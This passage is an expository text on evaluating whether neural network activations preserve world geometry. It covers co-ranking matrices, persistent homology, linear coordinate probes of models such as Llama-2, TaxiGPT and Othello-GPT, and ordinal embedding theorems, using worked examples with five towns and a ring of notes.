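We can read all these scores from a single table, which Lee and Verleysen named the co-ranking matrix. For every item, we rank the others by distance in the world and again by distance among the activations. The entry in row *a*, column *b* is the number of times an item with true rank *a* has rank *b* among the activations. The table for the bent copy is as follows.

| True rank | Rank 1 in copy | Rank 2 in copy | Rank 3 in copy | Rank 4 in copy |
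|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Every row and column adds up to 5, because each of the five towns has exactly one neighbour of each rank. The scaled and root copies have 5 along the diagonal and 0 everywhere else.

To get the scores for *k* = 2, we draw lines below the second row and to the right of the second column. The entries in the top-left block add up to 8, so 8 of the 10 neighbours are shared. The bottom-left block holds the two false neighbours. Trustworthiness gives row 3 a weight of 1 and row 4 a weight of 2, which gives the total of 3 found earlier. The top-right block holds the two lost neighbours, both in column 4, so continuity gives each a weight of 2. Moving the lines gives the scores for any other *k*.

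Lueks and colleagues object that a sharp cutoff at *k* decides both which neighbours matter and which errors count. An item can fall from first to *k*-th place without penalty, but a fall from *k*-th to the next place is an error. In their example, points lie in a row at equal distances, and each swaps places with the point beside it (*a* with *b*, *c* with *d*). Most people would call this a minor disturbance, because no rank changes by more than 4, but the share of common neighbours stays imperfect however large the neighbourhood. Lueks and colleagues replace *k* with two settings, one for the ranks of interest and one for the size of error to tolerate. Trustworthiness and continuity avoid half of the problem, because a fall from *k*-th to the next place adds only 1 to the penalty, but they still ignore all reordering inside the neighbourhood.

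Ties can also distort the matrix. Lee and Verleysen break them by the items' order in the data. If a network sends all five towns to the same point, all its distances are tied, and each town's two "nearest" towns are the first two others in the alphabet. Because the alphabetical order follows the road, this collapsed network gets a trustworthiness of 0.60 with *k* = 2, which is above chance. Shuffling the items before computing the ranks removes this advantage.

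### What persistent homology detects and ignores

Persistent homology records the thresholds at which pieces, loops and voids appear and disappear, but it doesn't check any item's list of neighbours. A persistence diagram plots each of these features as a point, with the threshold at which it appears on the horizontal axis and the threshold at which it disappears on the vertical axis. Features that last over a wide range of thresholds lie far above the diagonal.

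The twelve notes of an octave can be spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1 in order of pitch (C, C sharp, D and so on back to C), so that adjacent notes are 0.52 apart. When the threshold reaches 0.52, all the links between adjacent notes appear at once and form a loop. Longer links then fill in the edge of the loop, but a hole remains in the middle until the threshold reaches 1.73. At that point, notes four steps apart become linked, and filled triangles such as C–E–G sharp cover the hole. The diagram therefore has one loop, at (0.52, 1.73), while the diagram for the road through the five towns has none.

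A network might instead arrange the notes in the circle of fifths, the order C, G, D, A and so on that musicians use to relate keys. This is also a ring of twelve evenly spaced points, so its persistence diagram is identical to the pitch ring's. Persistent homology detects the ring but not the order of the notes on it. The notes next to C are now G and F, and only F sharp is farther from C in the pitch ring. With *k* = 2, trustworthiness and continuity are both 0.12, far below the chance level of 0.52.

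The same happens with clusters. In the earlier example of four villages, P and Q lie at 0 and 1 km and R and S at 100 and 102 km. They start as four separate pieces, which join at thresholds of 1, 2 and 99 km. The large gap between 2 and 99 km shows that there are two clusters. If Q and R swap positions, the thresholds stay the same, although each cluster now contains one village from each original cluster. The thresholds don't even determine the sizes of the clusters, because villages at 0, 1, 3 and 102 km have the same three thresholds but form a group of three and a single outlier.

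A matching diagram is therefore evidence about a representation's overall shape, but it doesn't show that the shape corresponds to the world item by item. We can recover some of that information by recording which two items are joined by each link between separate pieces. Cheret and colleagues note that these links form the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items. Researchers can compare two representations by counting the links their trees share.

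### How large an error neighbourhoods can survive

A trained network's distances always contain errors, so it helps to know how large they can be before a neighbourhood changes. The answer depends on the gap between the *k*-th neighbour and the next. For item $i$, let $r_k(i)$ be the true distance to its *k*-th neighbour, and let the margin $\gamma_k$ be the smallest gap $r_{k+1}(i)-r_k(i)$ for any item. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, states the following result, which he calls a standard lemma. If every represented distance $\hat d$ satisfies

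$$|\hat d(i,j)-d(i,j)|<\gamma_k/2,$$

then every item keeps exactly the same *k* nearest neighbours.

The proof compares the represented distances of true neighbours and other items. A true neighbour of $i$ is at most $r_k(i)$ away, so its represented distance is less than $r_k(i)+\gamma_k/2$. Any other item is at least $r_{k+1}(i)$ away, so its represented distance is more than $r_{k+1}(i)-\gamma_k/2$. The gap between $r_k(i)$ and $r_{k+1}(i)$ is at least $\gamma_k$, so every true neighbour is still closer to $i$ in the representation than any other item.

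For the five towns with *k* = 1, the smallest gap is 1 km. D, for instance, is 4 km from C and 5 km from E. Errors below 0.5 km therefore can't change any town's nearest neighbour. When D moved to 7.6 km and E to 12.1 km in the earlier example, the largest error was 0.6 km, just over the limit, and D's nearest neighbour changed. Larger errors don't always have this effect. The bent copy shortens the distance from A to E by 3.94 km and still keeps every nearest neighbour. The scaled copy keeps them too, but it would fail the condition if we didn't first divide its distances by 2.

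The limit is lower when we know only how far the points have moved, not how much the distances have changed. Both ends of a distance can move, so a shift of 0.25 km per town can change a distance by 0.5 km. Sumiya (2026), in *Finite and Dynamic Stability Horizons for Nearest-Neighbor Future Structures*, proves that neighbours stay the same if no point moves by as much as a quarter of the gap, and that no larger fraction would work in general. On the road, moving C back to 2.75, D forward to 7.25 and E back to 11.75 puts D exactly 4.5 km from both C and E.

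*Diffusion Operator Geometry of Feedforward Representations*, a 2026 paper on the geometry of network layers, proves that if a point's *k*-th and next neighbours are equally far away, an arbitrarily small movement can change the neighbour graph. In the ring of notes with *k* = 1, every note has such a tie, because the notes on either side are equally close. With *k* = 2 the tie disappears, and the gap between the distances to the second and third neighbours is 0.48.

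For large data sets, the guarantee for the whole graph is usually too weak to be useful, because the single smallest gap determines it. Sumiya applied it to 585 particles in a simulated fluid at three moments, with five neighbours each. The smallest of the 1,755 gaps was so narrow that the guarantee covered only movements of up to about a millionth of a unit in standardised coordinates. With the 39,585 places of Gurnee and Tegmark, near-ties would be hard to avoid. But both proofs also work for one item at a time. Town E has a gap of 4 km between its first and second neighbours, so its nearest neighbour stays the same despite errors of up to 2 km. Counting the items with a large enough gap is therefore more informative than checking whether all of them have one.

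Dalla Riva's lemma establishes what would follow if a network's distances were accurate, but gives no reason to expect that they are. Dalla Riva proves exact proportionality only for a simplified linear model with evenly distributed random tasks, and describes the question as open for deep networks.

### Why loops are more stable than neighbours

Persistence diagrams have a guarantee of their own, the stability theorem. Cheret and colleagues credit it to work by Cohen-Steiner and colleagues (2007) and Chazal and colleagues (2009, 2016), and state it as

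$$d_B\bigl(\mathrm{Dgm}_p(X),\mathrm{Dgm}_p(Y)\bigr)\le 2\,d_{GH}(X,Y).$$

Here $X$ and $Y$ are two sets of points with their distances, and $p$ is the kind of feature (0 for pieces, 1 for loops, 2 for voids). The bottleneck distance $d_B$ is the largest shift in either coordinate when the points of the two diagrams are paired to make that shift as small as possible. Points without a partner count by their distance to the diagonal. The Gromov–Hausdorff distance $d_{GH}$ is half the largest difference between corresponding distances when the items themselves are matched to make that difference as small as possible. If no distance changes by more than ε, then $d_{GH}$ is at most ε/2, so thresholds shift by at most ε, the limit used earlier for the bent copy.

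The most favourable matching can pair points that have different names. The circle of fifths matches the pitch ring perfectly when notes can be matched to different notes, so $d_{GH}$ is zero even though the notes are in the wrong order.

The loop of notes lasts from 0.52 to 1.73, a span of 1.21. To remove it, a network would have to change some distance by at least half that span, about 0.61. Neighbourhoods of size 2 are guaranteed to be preserved only if no distance changes by more than half their gap of 0.48, which is 0.24. Errors between 0.24 and 0.61 can therefore change which notes are neighbours but can't remove the loop. This makes finding a ring in a network's activations weaker evidence of accurate distances than finding the right neighbours would be.

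Cheret and colleagues add that the theorem requires a limit on the largest error, which a small average error doesn't provide. A few thousand of Gurnee and Tegmark's 783 million pairs could be badly wrong without visibly changing the average.

### Neighbourhoods can need fewer dimensions than distances

A representation might also keep neighbourhoods in a space too small for the distances. Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, compare the two requirements. For a number α of at most 1, an embedding $f$ has distortion 1/α if some constant $c$ satisfies

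$$\alpha c\,d(x,y)\le \|f(x)-f(y)\|\le c\,d(x,y)$$

for all pairs. Metric preservation is the case α = 1, while α = ½ allows some pairs to be stretched up to twice as much as others. To preserve neighbourhoods, by contrast, an embedding needs only a threshold $r$ such that neighbours are closer than $r$ and all other pairs are at least α$r$ apart. "Neighbours" here means all pairs within a fixed distance in the original space, whatever their number.

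Low distortion guarantees this kind of neighbourhood preservation, but Snoeck and colleagues show that the reverse is far from true. Take $n$ items that are all equally far apart. For any fixed distortion, the number of dimensions they need grows with the logarithm of $n$. But one dimension is enough to preserve their neighbourhoods, with the items placed at 1, 2, 3 and so on along a line. If the cutoff for neighbours is longer than the common distance, all the items are neighbours, and $r = n$ covers them all. If it is shorter, none are neighbours, and $r = 1$ keeps them apart.

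The example is extreme because a set in which every point or no point is a neighbour has no neighbourhood structure to lose. The root copy is more instructive because its distances need $n-1$ dimensions for $n$ towns, as explained earlier, but the road itself has the same neighbour lists in one dimension.

Snoeck and colleagues prove that, for almost all graphs on $n$ items, even preserving neighbourhoods takes a number of dimensions that grows with the logarithm of $n$. If a single cutoff on Euclidean distance must separate neighbours from the rest, the number grows in proportion to $n$. Paths and rings are among the exceptions, needing only a few dimensions whatever their length. Places on the Earth are another, since their positions on the globe preserve all their neighbourhoods in three dimensions. Relations that don't come from a physical space, such as links between concepts, may have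 no such compact arrangement.

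## What do the success and failure of a coordinate probe show?

The tests so far compare distances, but most published claims that a network contains a map rest on a coordinate probe. The usual probe multiplies an activation $a$ by a table of weights $W$ and adds a constant $b$. Researchers choose $W$ and $b$ so that $Wa+b$ comes as close as possible to the true coordinates of the training items, then report $R^2$ for items they held back. An $R^2$ of 1 means every prediction is exact. Always guessing the average position gives 0, and worse guesses give negative values.

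### Exact distances guarantee a linear probe

If activations preserve the metric, a linear probe has to succeed. To see why, choose one training item with position $x_0$ and activation $a_0$, and measure everything from there, so that $u_i=x_i-x_0$ and $v_i=a_i-a_0$. All lengths and distances among the $v_i$ are then λ times those among the $u_i$. Lengths and distances determine inner products, because

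$$v_i\cdot v_j=\tfrac12\bigl(\|v_i\|^2+\|v_j\|^2-\|v_i-v_j\|^2\bigr),$$

so every inner product among the $v_i$ is λ² times its counterpart among the $u_i$.

Now suppose that the training items span the space. On a line this takes two items, and on a plane it takes three that don't lie on one line. We can then write the position of any new item as a combination of training positions, $u=\sum c_k u_k$. The same combination gives its activation, because expanding the square leaves only inner products:

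$$\Bigl\|v-\sum c_k v_k\Bigr\|^2=\lambda^2\Bigl\|u-\sum c_k u_k\Bigr\|^2=0.$$

The activation is therefore a linear function of position, $v=Lu$. Since $L$ multiplies all inner products by λ², it satisfies $L^\top L=\lambda^2 I$, and we can solve for the position:

$$x=x_0+\lambda^{-2}L^\top(a-a_0).$$

This is a linear probe. Any other linear probe that fits the training items exactly will also be right about new items, because it applies the same combination to positions it already fits. In the scaled copy, towns A and B are enough to fit the probe. Their activations are 0 and 2 and their positions are 0 and 1 km, so the probe halves each activation and correctly places E, whose activation is 24, at 12 km.

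If a linear probe still makes errors after training on items that span the space, the activations do not preserve the metric exactly. They may still preserve the ranking or the neighbours.

### A perfect probe with the wrong distances

The guarantee doesn't work in reverse. Suppose an activation consists of the coordinates and some unrelated content $c$ in perpendicular directions, so that $a=(\lambda x,\,c)$. By Pythagoras,

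$$\|a_i-a_j\|^2=\lambda^2\|x_i-x_j\|^2+\|c_i-c_j\|^2.$$

A probe can give the unrelated content a weight of zero, however large it is, but the distances include all of it.

For example, a network might represent each of the five towns by its position in kilometres and the number of stalls in its market.

| Town | Activation (km, stalls) | Nearest town by road | Nearest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
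| A | (0, 0) | B | C |
| B | (1, 50) | A | D |
| C | (3, 10) | B | A |
| D | (7, 40) | C | B |
| E | (12, 20) | D | C |

A linear probe trained on any three of these towns predicts the coordinates of the other two exactly. But the representation still fails at all three levels. Every town has the wrong nearest neighbour, and the Spearman correlation between road distances and activation distances is −0.21.

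The example also shows why we shouldn't confuse two uses of Spearman's correlation. Gurnee and Tegmark correlate their probes' predictions with true latitude and true longitude separately, so they rank places along an axis. For the towns above, that correlation would be 1. Ordinal preservation instead concerns the ranking of pairs by distance, which a probe's predictions don't test.

A probe can even succeed when the activations contain no geography, a possibility Gurnee and Tegmark raise themselves. Suppose a network has one dimension for each country, set to 1 if a place is in that country and 0 otherwise. Any two places in different countries are then √2 apart, so France is as far from Belgium as from Chile. But a linear probe can weight each country's dimension by the latitude of that country's centre, and do the same for longitude. The probe learns the layout of the countries from the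 coordinates in its training data, and uses the activations only to identify which country a place is in.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, predicted the coordinates of each place in Gurnee and Tegmark's dataset from the average position of the training places in its true country. This gave an $R^2$ of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, which is better than any probe that Gurnee and Tegmark trained on Llama-2. A high score on randomly chosen test places therefore doesn't show that a representation is a map of the world, because encoding each place's country would be enough to achieve it.

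### How a probe can fail while the relations survive

The root copy keeps the full ranking of distances, so it is a good test of what a failed probe means. Suppose we train a probe on towns A to D and hold back E. When several probes fit the training towns exactly, a common choice is the one with the smallest weights, called the minimum-norm probe. (Gurnee and Tegmark used ridge regression, which adds a penalty for large weights. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, ridge regression approaches the minimum-norm probe.)

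In the root copy, each stretch of road has its own dimension, and the stretches are 1, √2, 2 and √5 long. To get towns A to D right, the probe needs weights of 1, √2 and 2 on the first three dimensions. The fourth is zero for all four towns, so the training data don't constrain its weight, and the minimum-norm probe sets it to zero. E is at (1, √2, 2, √5), so the prediction is

$$1\times1+\sqrt2\times\sqrt2+2\times2+0\times\sqrt5=7.$$

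The probe puts E at 7 km, the same position as D, although E is actually at 12 km. The ranking of distances alone confines E to between 11 and 13 km. A weight of √5 on the fourth dimension would have added the missing 5 km.

The result depends on which town we hold out. If we hold out C instead, the probe puts it at exactly 3 km. In the root copy, a minimum-norm probe interpolates linearly between the nearest training towns on either side, which gives the correct position for any town between them. Beyond the last training town, it repeats that town's position. The probe would therefore get a perfect score on randomly chosen towns from the middle of the road but fail completely at the far end. Adding more training towns doesn't help, because each new town at the end of the road lies in a new direction.

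The probe also places E at 7 km on the bent copy. When it is fitted to A to D, it gives both of the copy's dimensions a weight of 1. The step from D to E goes 4 to the left and 4 up, so the two changes cancel and the probe gives E the same position as D. It makes the same mistake on both copies, even though only the root copy preserves the ranking.

Curved coordinates cause a different kind of failure. If a network stored the Earth as a perfect sphere, a linear probe could recover positions along three perpendicular axes exactly. But researchers usually train probes to predict latitude and longitude. Latitude rises almost in proportion to height above the plane of the equator. Longitude jumps from 180 to −180 degrees at a line in the middle of the Pacific, although places just either side of it have nearly identical activations. For places spread evenly over the globe, the best linear probe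 has an $R^2$ of 0.99 for latitude but only 0.56 for longitude, even though the network stores every position exactly. The loss would be smaller for real places, since few of them are near that line.

A probe can also fail because the network uses different frames in different contexts. Suppose the activation for a town is its distance from A in half of all contexts and its distance from E in the other half, so that a town at $p$ km has the activation $p$ or $12-p$. Within each context, the distances between towns are exact. But a single linear probe trained on all contexts has an $R^2$ of zero, because the activation rises with position in one half of the data and falls equally fast in the other. A separate probe for each half would be perfect.

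Something similar happened with Othello-GPT, a network trained on the moves of the board game Othello. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) compares two linear probes for the contents of each square. A probe that classifies squares as black, white or empty is right 74 per cent of the time. A probe that uses the labels mine, theirs and empty, which *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* introduced, is right 99 per cent of the time. The players take turns, so a black disc is "mine" on one move and "theirs" on the next, and a linear probe for black would have to reverse its weights after every move.

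Garg also shows that the first result was misleading. A simple baseline that labels each disc by who placed it, without accounting for later colour changes, scores 80 per cent for black and white and 81 per cent for mine and theirs. The network seemed to represent less than this baseline when judged by the black-and-white probe, but the mine-and-theirs probe showed that it tracked nearly the whole board.

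Finally, a probe may fail because it has too few training items. If we replaced the market stalls in the earlier example with a thousand unrelated numbers and had only a hundred training towns, the minimum-norm probe would spread its weights over the unrelated dimensions and make large errors on new towns, even though position still had its own dimension. The probe would fit the training towns perfectly, but this wouldn't show that the representation encodes position, since a linear probe with more weights than training items can usually fit any coordinates, even random ones.

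### The taxi model that groups intersections by legal turns

A network trained on taxi routes shows an unusually clear contrast between what a probe finds and how the activations are arranged. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained several transformers, the type of network behind language models, on routes through Manhattan. Each route lists an origin, a destination and a series of turns such as N or SW, but no coordinates. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the transformer trained on random walks, which they call TaxiGPT.

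For each intersection, Beckmann and colleagues averaged the activations from many rides that passed through it. They trained a linear probe on 80 per cent of the intersections and tested it on the rest. At layer 6 of 48, the probe had an $R^2$ of 0.988 for both latitude and longitude. The same probe on a network with random weights scored 0.534 and 0.474. These scores are far above zero, probably because rides through neighbouring intersections share many origins and destinations, so the intersections have similar average activations even without training. Training accounts for nearly all of the variance that the probe on the random network leaves unexplained.

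The distances between activations reflect legal next moves more than location. At layer 18, Beckmann and colleagues grouped the intersections by similarity of activation into 104 clusters, to match the number of different sets of legal next moves in Manhattan. They compared these clusters with the sets of legal moves and with 104 geographic clusters, using adjusted mutual information, which is about 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groupings. The score was 0.574 for legal moves and 0.192 for location. In 61 per cent of cases, the activation nearest to an intersection's own belonged to an intersection with the same legal moves.

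Location has a weaker effect on the distances. Among pairs of intersections with the same legal moves, cosine similarity averaged 0.290 for the fifth that were closest on the map and 0.213 for the fifth that were farthest apart. As with the market stalls, the activations contain precise coordinates, but other content has more influence on which items are close together. The probe and cluster results come from different layers, but that is unlikely to explain the contrast, because coordinates remain linearly readable in later layers.

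Grouping intersections by legal moves is useful because when the network confuses two intersections with similar activations, the turn it outputs is usually legal at both.

The network's knowledge of which intersections connect doesn't depend on close activations either. Beckmann and colleagues inserted the activation pattern of one intersection, gave the network a move and recorded which intersection's pattern grew most in response. That pattern belonged to the correct next intersection for 76.6 per cent of 8,934 streets. A neighbourhood score based on distances would miss this knowledge, because it shows in how activations change after a move.

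Vafa and colleagues had judged the same network much less favourably. A probe could identify the taxi's current intersection with 99 per cent accuracy, and almost all of the network's next turns were legal. They then sampled its routes between 6,400 pairs of intersections and reconstructed a street map from those routes. Their algorithm kept the true intersections and added a false street only when a turn fitted no real one. The resulting map contained streets that pointed in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. To check whether occasional mistakes could explain this, they took correct routes and randomly changed turns at the network's error rate. The map from these routes was much closer to the real one.

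Beckmann and colleagues attribute the strange map mainly to the network losing track of the taxi's location. The sampled pairs were typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in training. In their own version of this test, 57.4 per cent of the illegal moves occurred when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and still had at least 20 to go. These states made up only 5.4 per cent of all states and almost never arose in training. This clustering may also be why randomly scattered errors did less damage to the reconstructed map.

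They tested the explanation by adding the correct intersection's pattern to the activations after every move. The share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent. With forced detours, the success rate rose from 63.1 to only 71.9 per cent, so many failures remained. The evidence favours the view that the layout is faithful but the network uses it unreliably over the view that the layout is incoherent. It doesn't show that the network uses the coordinates the probe found, and some philosophers would require such use before calling the representation a map.

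TaxiGPT does use the direction to its destination, which it represents as a point on a circle. Beckmann and colleagues therefore decoded the direction as an angle, with a median error of 18.1 degrees. A linear probe for compass degrees would have had the same kind of problem as one for longitude, because compass degrees jump from 360 back to 0. When the researchers removed the plane containing this circle, the share of the longest rides that reached their destination fell from 94 to 23 per cent, although almost all moves remained legal.

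### The orbit model's blurred coordinates

In 2025, Keyon Vafa and others trained another transformer to predict the motion of planets. They divided each axis of the plane into 7,000 bins and gave every bin its own vector of 768 numbers, called an embedding. The embeddings started random, so the network had to learn from the orbits which bins were next to each other.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that it learned this only roughly. The best linear probe on the embeddings had an $R^2$ of about 0.86 for each axis. The bins cover 100 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun). For evenly spaced positions over that range, this $R^2$ corresponds to a typical error of about 11 units, more than the distance from the Sun to Saturn. When Liu and colleagues passed a circular orbit through the probe, the orbit broke up into four clouds,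 one for each quarter of the circle, and the order within each cloud was largely lost.

They call this a "deal breaker" for learning gravity, because the force depends on the distance between two bodies. Their argument depends on the linear probe revealing all the spatial information available to the network. By the first derivation above, the score rules out exact metric preservation in these embeddings, but not a curved layout. Liu and colleagues concede that the network might store positions nonlinearly. A rank test on the distances among embeddings would help, because it doesn't require a straight axis.

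Their reply is that a good linear layout is achievable with different settings. In a simpler task with waves in one dimension, they found that the unexplained variance followed

$$1-R^2\approx 0.52\,D^{-1.15}\,V^{1.33},$$

where $D$ is the amount of training data and $V$ the number of bins. Doubling the number of bins multiplies the unexplained variance by about 2.5, while doubling the data divides it by about 2.2. More bins therefore require more than a proportional increase in data. Longer embeddings made little difference beyond about eight dimensions. The poor layout in the orbit model thus seems to result from dividing space too finely for the available data, and using fewer bins improved it dramatically.

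### Place names in Llama-2 and simpler inputs

Gurnee and Tegmark's 2023 probes of the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 had an $R^2$ of 0.91 for places around the world, 0.86 for the United States and 0.36 for New York City. Nonlinear probes did hardly any better. In *muddles about models*, the psychologist Gary Marcus accepted the results but objected that activations can correlate with space without representing it.

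Since a list of countries would score even higher, Gurnee and Tegmark also trained probes with one country, state or New York borough held out. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. Lower is better, and 0.5 is chance. With the largest model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 for held-out countries and from 0.121 to 0.188 for held-out states. For held-out boroughs it reached 0.433, not much better than chance.

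In plots of the predictions, the probe usually put a held-out country or state in the right direction but at the wrong absolute position. The kind of error depends on the representation. If activations contained only a separate dimension for each country, a minimum-norm probe would put a new country at the average position of the others. In the root copy, by contrast, a new town at the end of the road lands on its nearest training town. Llama-2's errors look more like the second pattern, so its activations probably contain more than country labels. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence, since a hierarchy of labels for regions larger or smaller than countries could have the same effect.

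When Barenholtz held out each of five continents in turn, the probes had a negative $R^2$ on every representation he tested, including those of the language models Llama-2 and Pythia. This means they did worse than always guessing the average. The result rules out an exact, flat map in latitude and longitude. But the root copy also fails on held-out regions, so we can't tell from this result whether the activations preserve the ranking of distances.

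Gurnee and Tegmark also gave the probe fewer weights by keeping only the directions in which the activations varied most. The first several directions separated types of place, such as cities and natural landmarks, rather than locations. As they added directions, the rank correlation between predicted and true coordinates rose quickly, but $R^2$ rose much more slowly. They concluded that location accounts for a noticeable part of the variation, but that the probe needs many weights to convert it into degrees.

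Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, use an even more constrained probe. They choose a few pairs of examples from opposite ends of a scale, add up the differences between their embeddings and use the result as an axis. They then check whether other items fall along it in the right order. This method recovered meaningful geographic structure without a trained probe, but the order of items along one axis doesn't rank the distances between them.

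Two studies from 2026 tested how much of the Llama-2 result can be obtained from simpler inputs. Garg used only spelling, counting all sequences of two to four characters in a name. Barenholtz used static word vectors, which assign each word a fixed list of numbers based on the words that occur near it in text. He represented each name by the average of its words' vectors. He also tested vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, which distinguish places that share a name.

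| Input | World | United States | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 70 billion parameters | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.36 |
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Spelling | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Averaged word vectors | 0.50–0.59 | – | – |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 | – | – |
| Average position of the true country | 0.96–0.97 | – | – |

For New York City, spelling predicts coordinates about as well as the activations of the largest model. Garg attributes this to borough names and numbers in place names, so the probe gives no good evidence of a street-level map. But at the larger scales, Llama-2's probes explain between 63 and 77 per cent of the variance that spelling leaves unexplained.

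Most of Llama-2's advantage over static word vectors comes from putting places in the right country. Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from the predicted and true coordinates, then correlated what was left. For the smaller Llama-2 model, the correlation was 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, compared with 0.06 and 0.05 for the widely used GloVe word vectors. Replacing every prediction with the average prediction for its country increased Llama-2's $R^2$ from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude, because its ordering within countries was too inaccurate to improve the overall score.

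However, a probe trained on the whole world can reduce its error only slightly by getting these details right, because almost all the variance in coordinates is between countries. When Barenholtz removed from the activations everything that country membership could linearly predict and trained a new probe on the remainder, the correlations within countries rose to 0.55 and 0.53. Llama-2 therefore contains considerably more local geography than the original probe recovered.

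A good score from static vectors doesn't show that Llama-2 lacks a map, either. Gurnee and Tegmark cite earlier work that recovered the approximate relative positions of cities from how often their names occur together in text, so static vectors might contain a rough map themselves. The baselines show that a network could get much of its geography from fixed word associations, without computing it from context. Barenholtz doesn't claim that language models lack an internal model of the world.

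His removal experiment also shows roughly how much else the activations contain. Country membership accounted for only a fifth to a quarter of their variance, but removing it made the original coordinates almost unreadable, with an $R^2$ of at most 0.01. The average squared distance between two activations is twice their total variance, so at least three quarters of it comes from differences that also exist among places in the same country, where true distances are comparatively short.

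## Can rankings or neighbour lists alone determine the distances?

The root copy preserves the ranking of distances, but a linear probe trained on A to D still places E 5 km short of its true position. The ranking constrains the towns more tightly than this failure suggests if we also know that they lie on a line. Four comparisons then imply the rest of the ranking of the ten road distances: A–B is shorter than B–C, A–C is shorter than C–D, C–D is shorter than D–E, and D–E is shorter than B–D. If we fix A at 0 and E at 12 km, B must lie between 0 and 2 km, C between 0 and 4 km, and D between 6 and 8 km. Their true positions are 1, 3 and 7 km.

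More towns would add more comparisons and narrow these ranges. Finding a layout from distance comparisons alone is called ordinal embedding, and its central question is whether the ranges eventually shrink to single points.

### A ruler made of comparisons

On a line, rankings determine the distances because comparisons can identify midpoints. *Recovering metric from full ordinal information* uses this idea to build a ruler.

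1. Take the two items that are farthest apart and call their distance 1.
2. Find the item whose larger distance to the two ends is as small as possible. This is the best available midpoint, so mark it ½.
3. Repeat the search within each half to get quarters, then eighths, for as long as there are items to use.
4. Compare every other distance with the distances between marks.

Each step uses only the ranking. For the five towns, the ends are A and E. D is the most central town because its farther end is 7 km away, compared with 9 km for C and 11 km for B. The ruler therefore puts D at 6 km, which is 1 km off, and the halving stops there because no town lies between D and E. With a town every few metres, the halving could continue many times, and any other layout on a line with the same ranking would have almost the same midpoints.

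### The uniqueness theorem

Researchers had conjectured since the 1960s that something similar holds in any number of dimensions. Kleindessner and Luxburg gave the first formal proof in *Uniqueness of Ordinal Embedding* (2014). Suppose more and more items fill a bounded, connected, open region of $d$-dimensional space, and for each number of items we take any $d$-dimensional layout with the same distance comparisons. As the number of items grows, the layout approaches a similarity transformation of the original, so all its distances become correct up to one common scale factor.

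Arias-Castro gave a simpler proof that also relies on midpoints. In the plane, let M be the midpoint of X and Y. X and Y are then the tips of two equilateral triangles that share a side centred on M. In the limit, a layout with the same comparisons keeps equal distances equal, so both triangles stay equilateral. Two different equilateral triangles can share a side only if they lie on opposite sides of it. M also stays equally far from the two ends of that side, and equally far from X and Y, so it remains the midpoint of X and Y. Repeated halving then determines the rest of the layout.

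Arias-Castro also proved that comparisons between pairs that share an item are enough. These are the comparisons in complete neighbour lists, which didn't determine the full ranking for the four villages P, Q, R and S. In a densely filled region, however, there are items between the pairs P–Q and R–S. We can find an item as far from Q as P is, then another at the same distance from that item, and continue until we reach a pair that shares an item with R–S. That pair is as far apart as P and Q, so comparing it with R–S tells us which of the two original distances is larger.

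For rankings to determine the distances, the region has to be connected. If towns fill the road from 0 to 1 km and again from 100 to 101 km, we can move the second group another 100 km away without changing which of any two distances is larger, however many towns there are. A network that represents items in widely separated clusters could therefore preserve the ranking perfectly without determining the size of the gap between them.

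The accuracy of the layout depends on the largest gap in the data. Let $\varepsilon_n$ be the greatest distance from any point of the region to the nearest of the $n$ items. Arias-Castro proved that the largest error is at most a constant times $\varepsilon_n$ when all comparisons are available. For comparisons that share an item, he proved only a weaker bound, proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon_n}$. If the items are evenly spread, $\varepsilon_n$ shrinks like $n^{-1/d}$, so halving the first bound takes about twice as many items on a line, four times as many in a plane and a thousand times as many in ten dimensions. If they are placed at random, $\varepsilon_n$ shrinks slightly more slowly, like $(\log n/n)^{1/d}$. Arias-Castro left open whether a faster rate is possible, even on a line. He gave no numerical value for the constant, so we can't use the theorem to calculate how accurate a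 layout of Gurnee and Tegmark's 39,585 places would be.

### How many comparisons are enough?

Most of the 31 trillion triplet comparisons among those places are redundant. Arias-Castro cites a counting argument by Kevin Jamieson and Robert Nowak showing that recovering every comparison among $n$ items takes at least some constant times $n\log n$ of them. On a line, for example, $n$ items have $n!$ possible orders, or half as many if an order and its reverse count as the same. In the worst case, each answer rules out at most half of the remaining orders. For 39,585 places, this gives a minimum of about 550,000 comparisons.

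We can recover an approximate layout by choosing some items as landmarks, whose positions may be unknown. For every item, we then ask which landmark in each pair is closer. A hundred landmarks would require about 196 million comparisons, less than a hundred-thousandth of the total. Arias-Castro showed that the layout still converges to the original if the landmarks gradually fill the region, however slowly their number grows.

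Finding the layout is a separate problem. Arias-Castro proves success for only one procedure, which repeatedly places the landmarks at random until they satisfy every comparison. Its expected running time is finite but probably grows faster than any power of the number of landmarks. The practical methods he recommends have no guarantee of success.

Comparisons may also contain errors, especially when they come from human judgements. Jain, Jamieson and Nowak (2016), in *Finite Sample Prediction and Recovery Bounds for Ordinal Embedding*, studied answers that are each wrong with some probability. To predict new answers well, the number of comparisons must scale like $d\,n\log n$. To recover distances, they also needed to know how the probability of an answer depends on the distances. In one common model, the logarithm of the odds equals the difference between the two squared distances. Under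 this model, people get near-ties wrong almost half the time and clear cases wrong rarely, so the error rate indicates the size of the difference.

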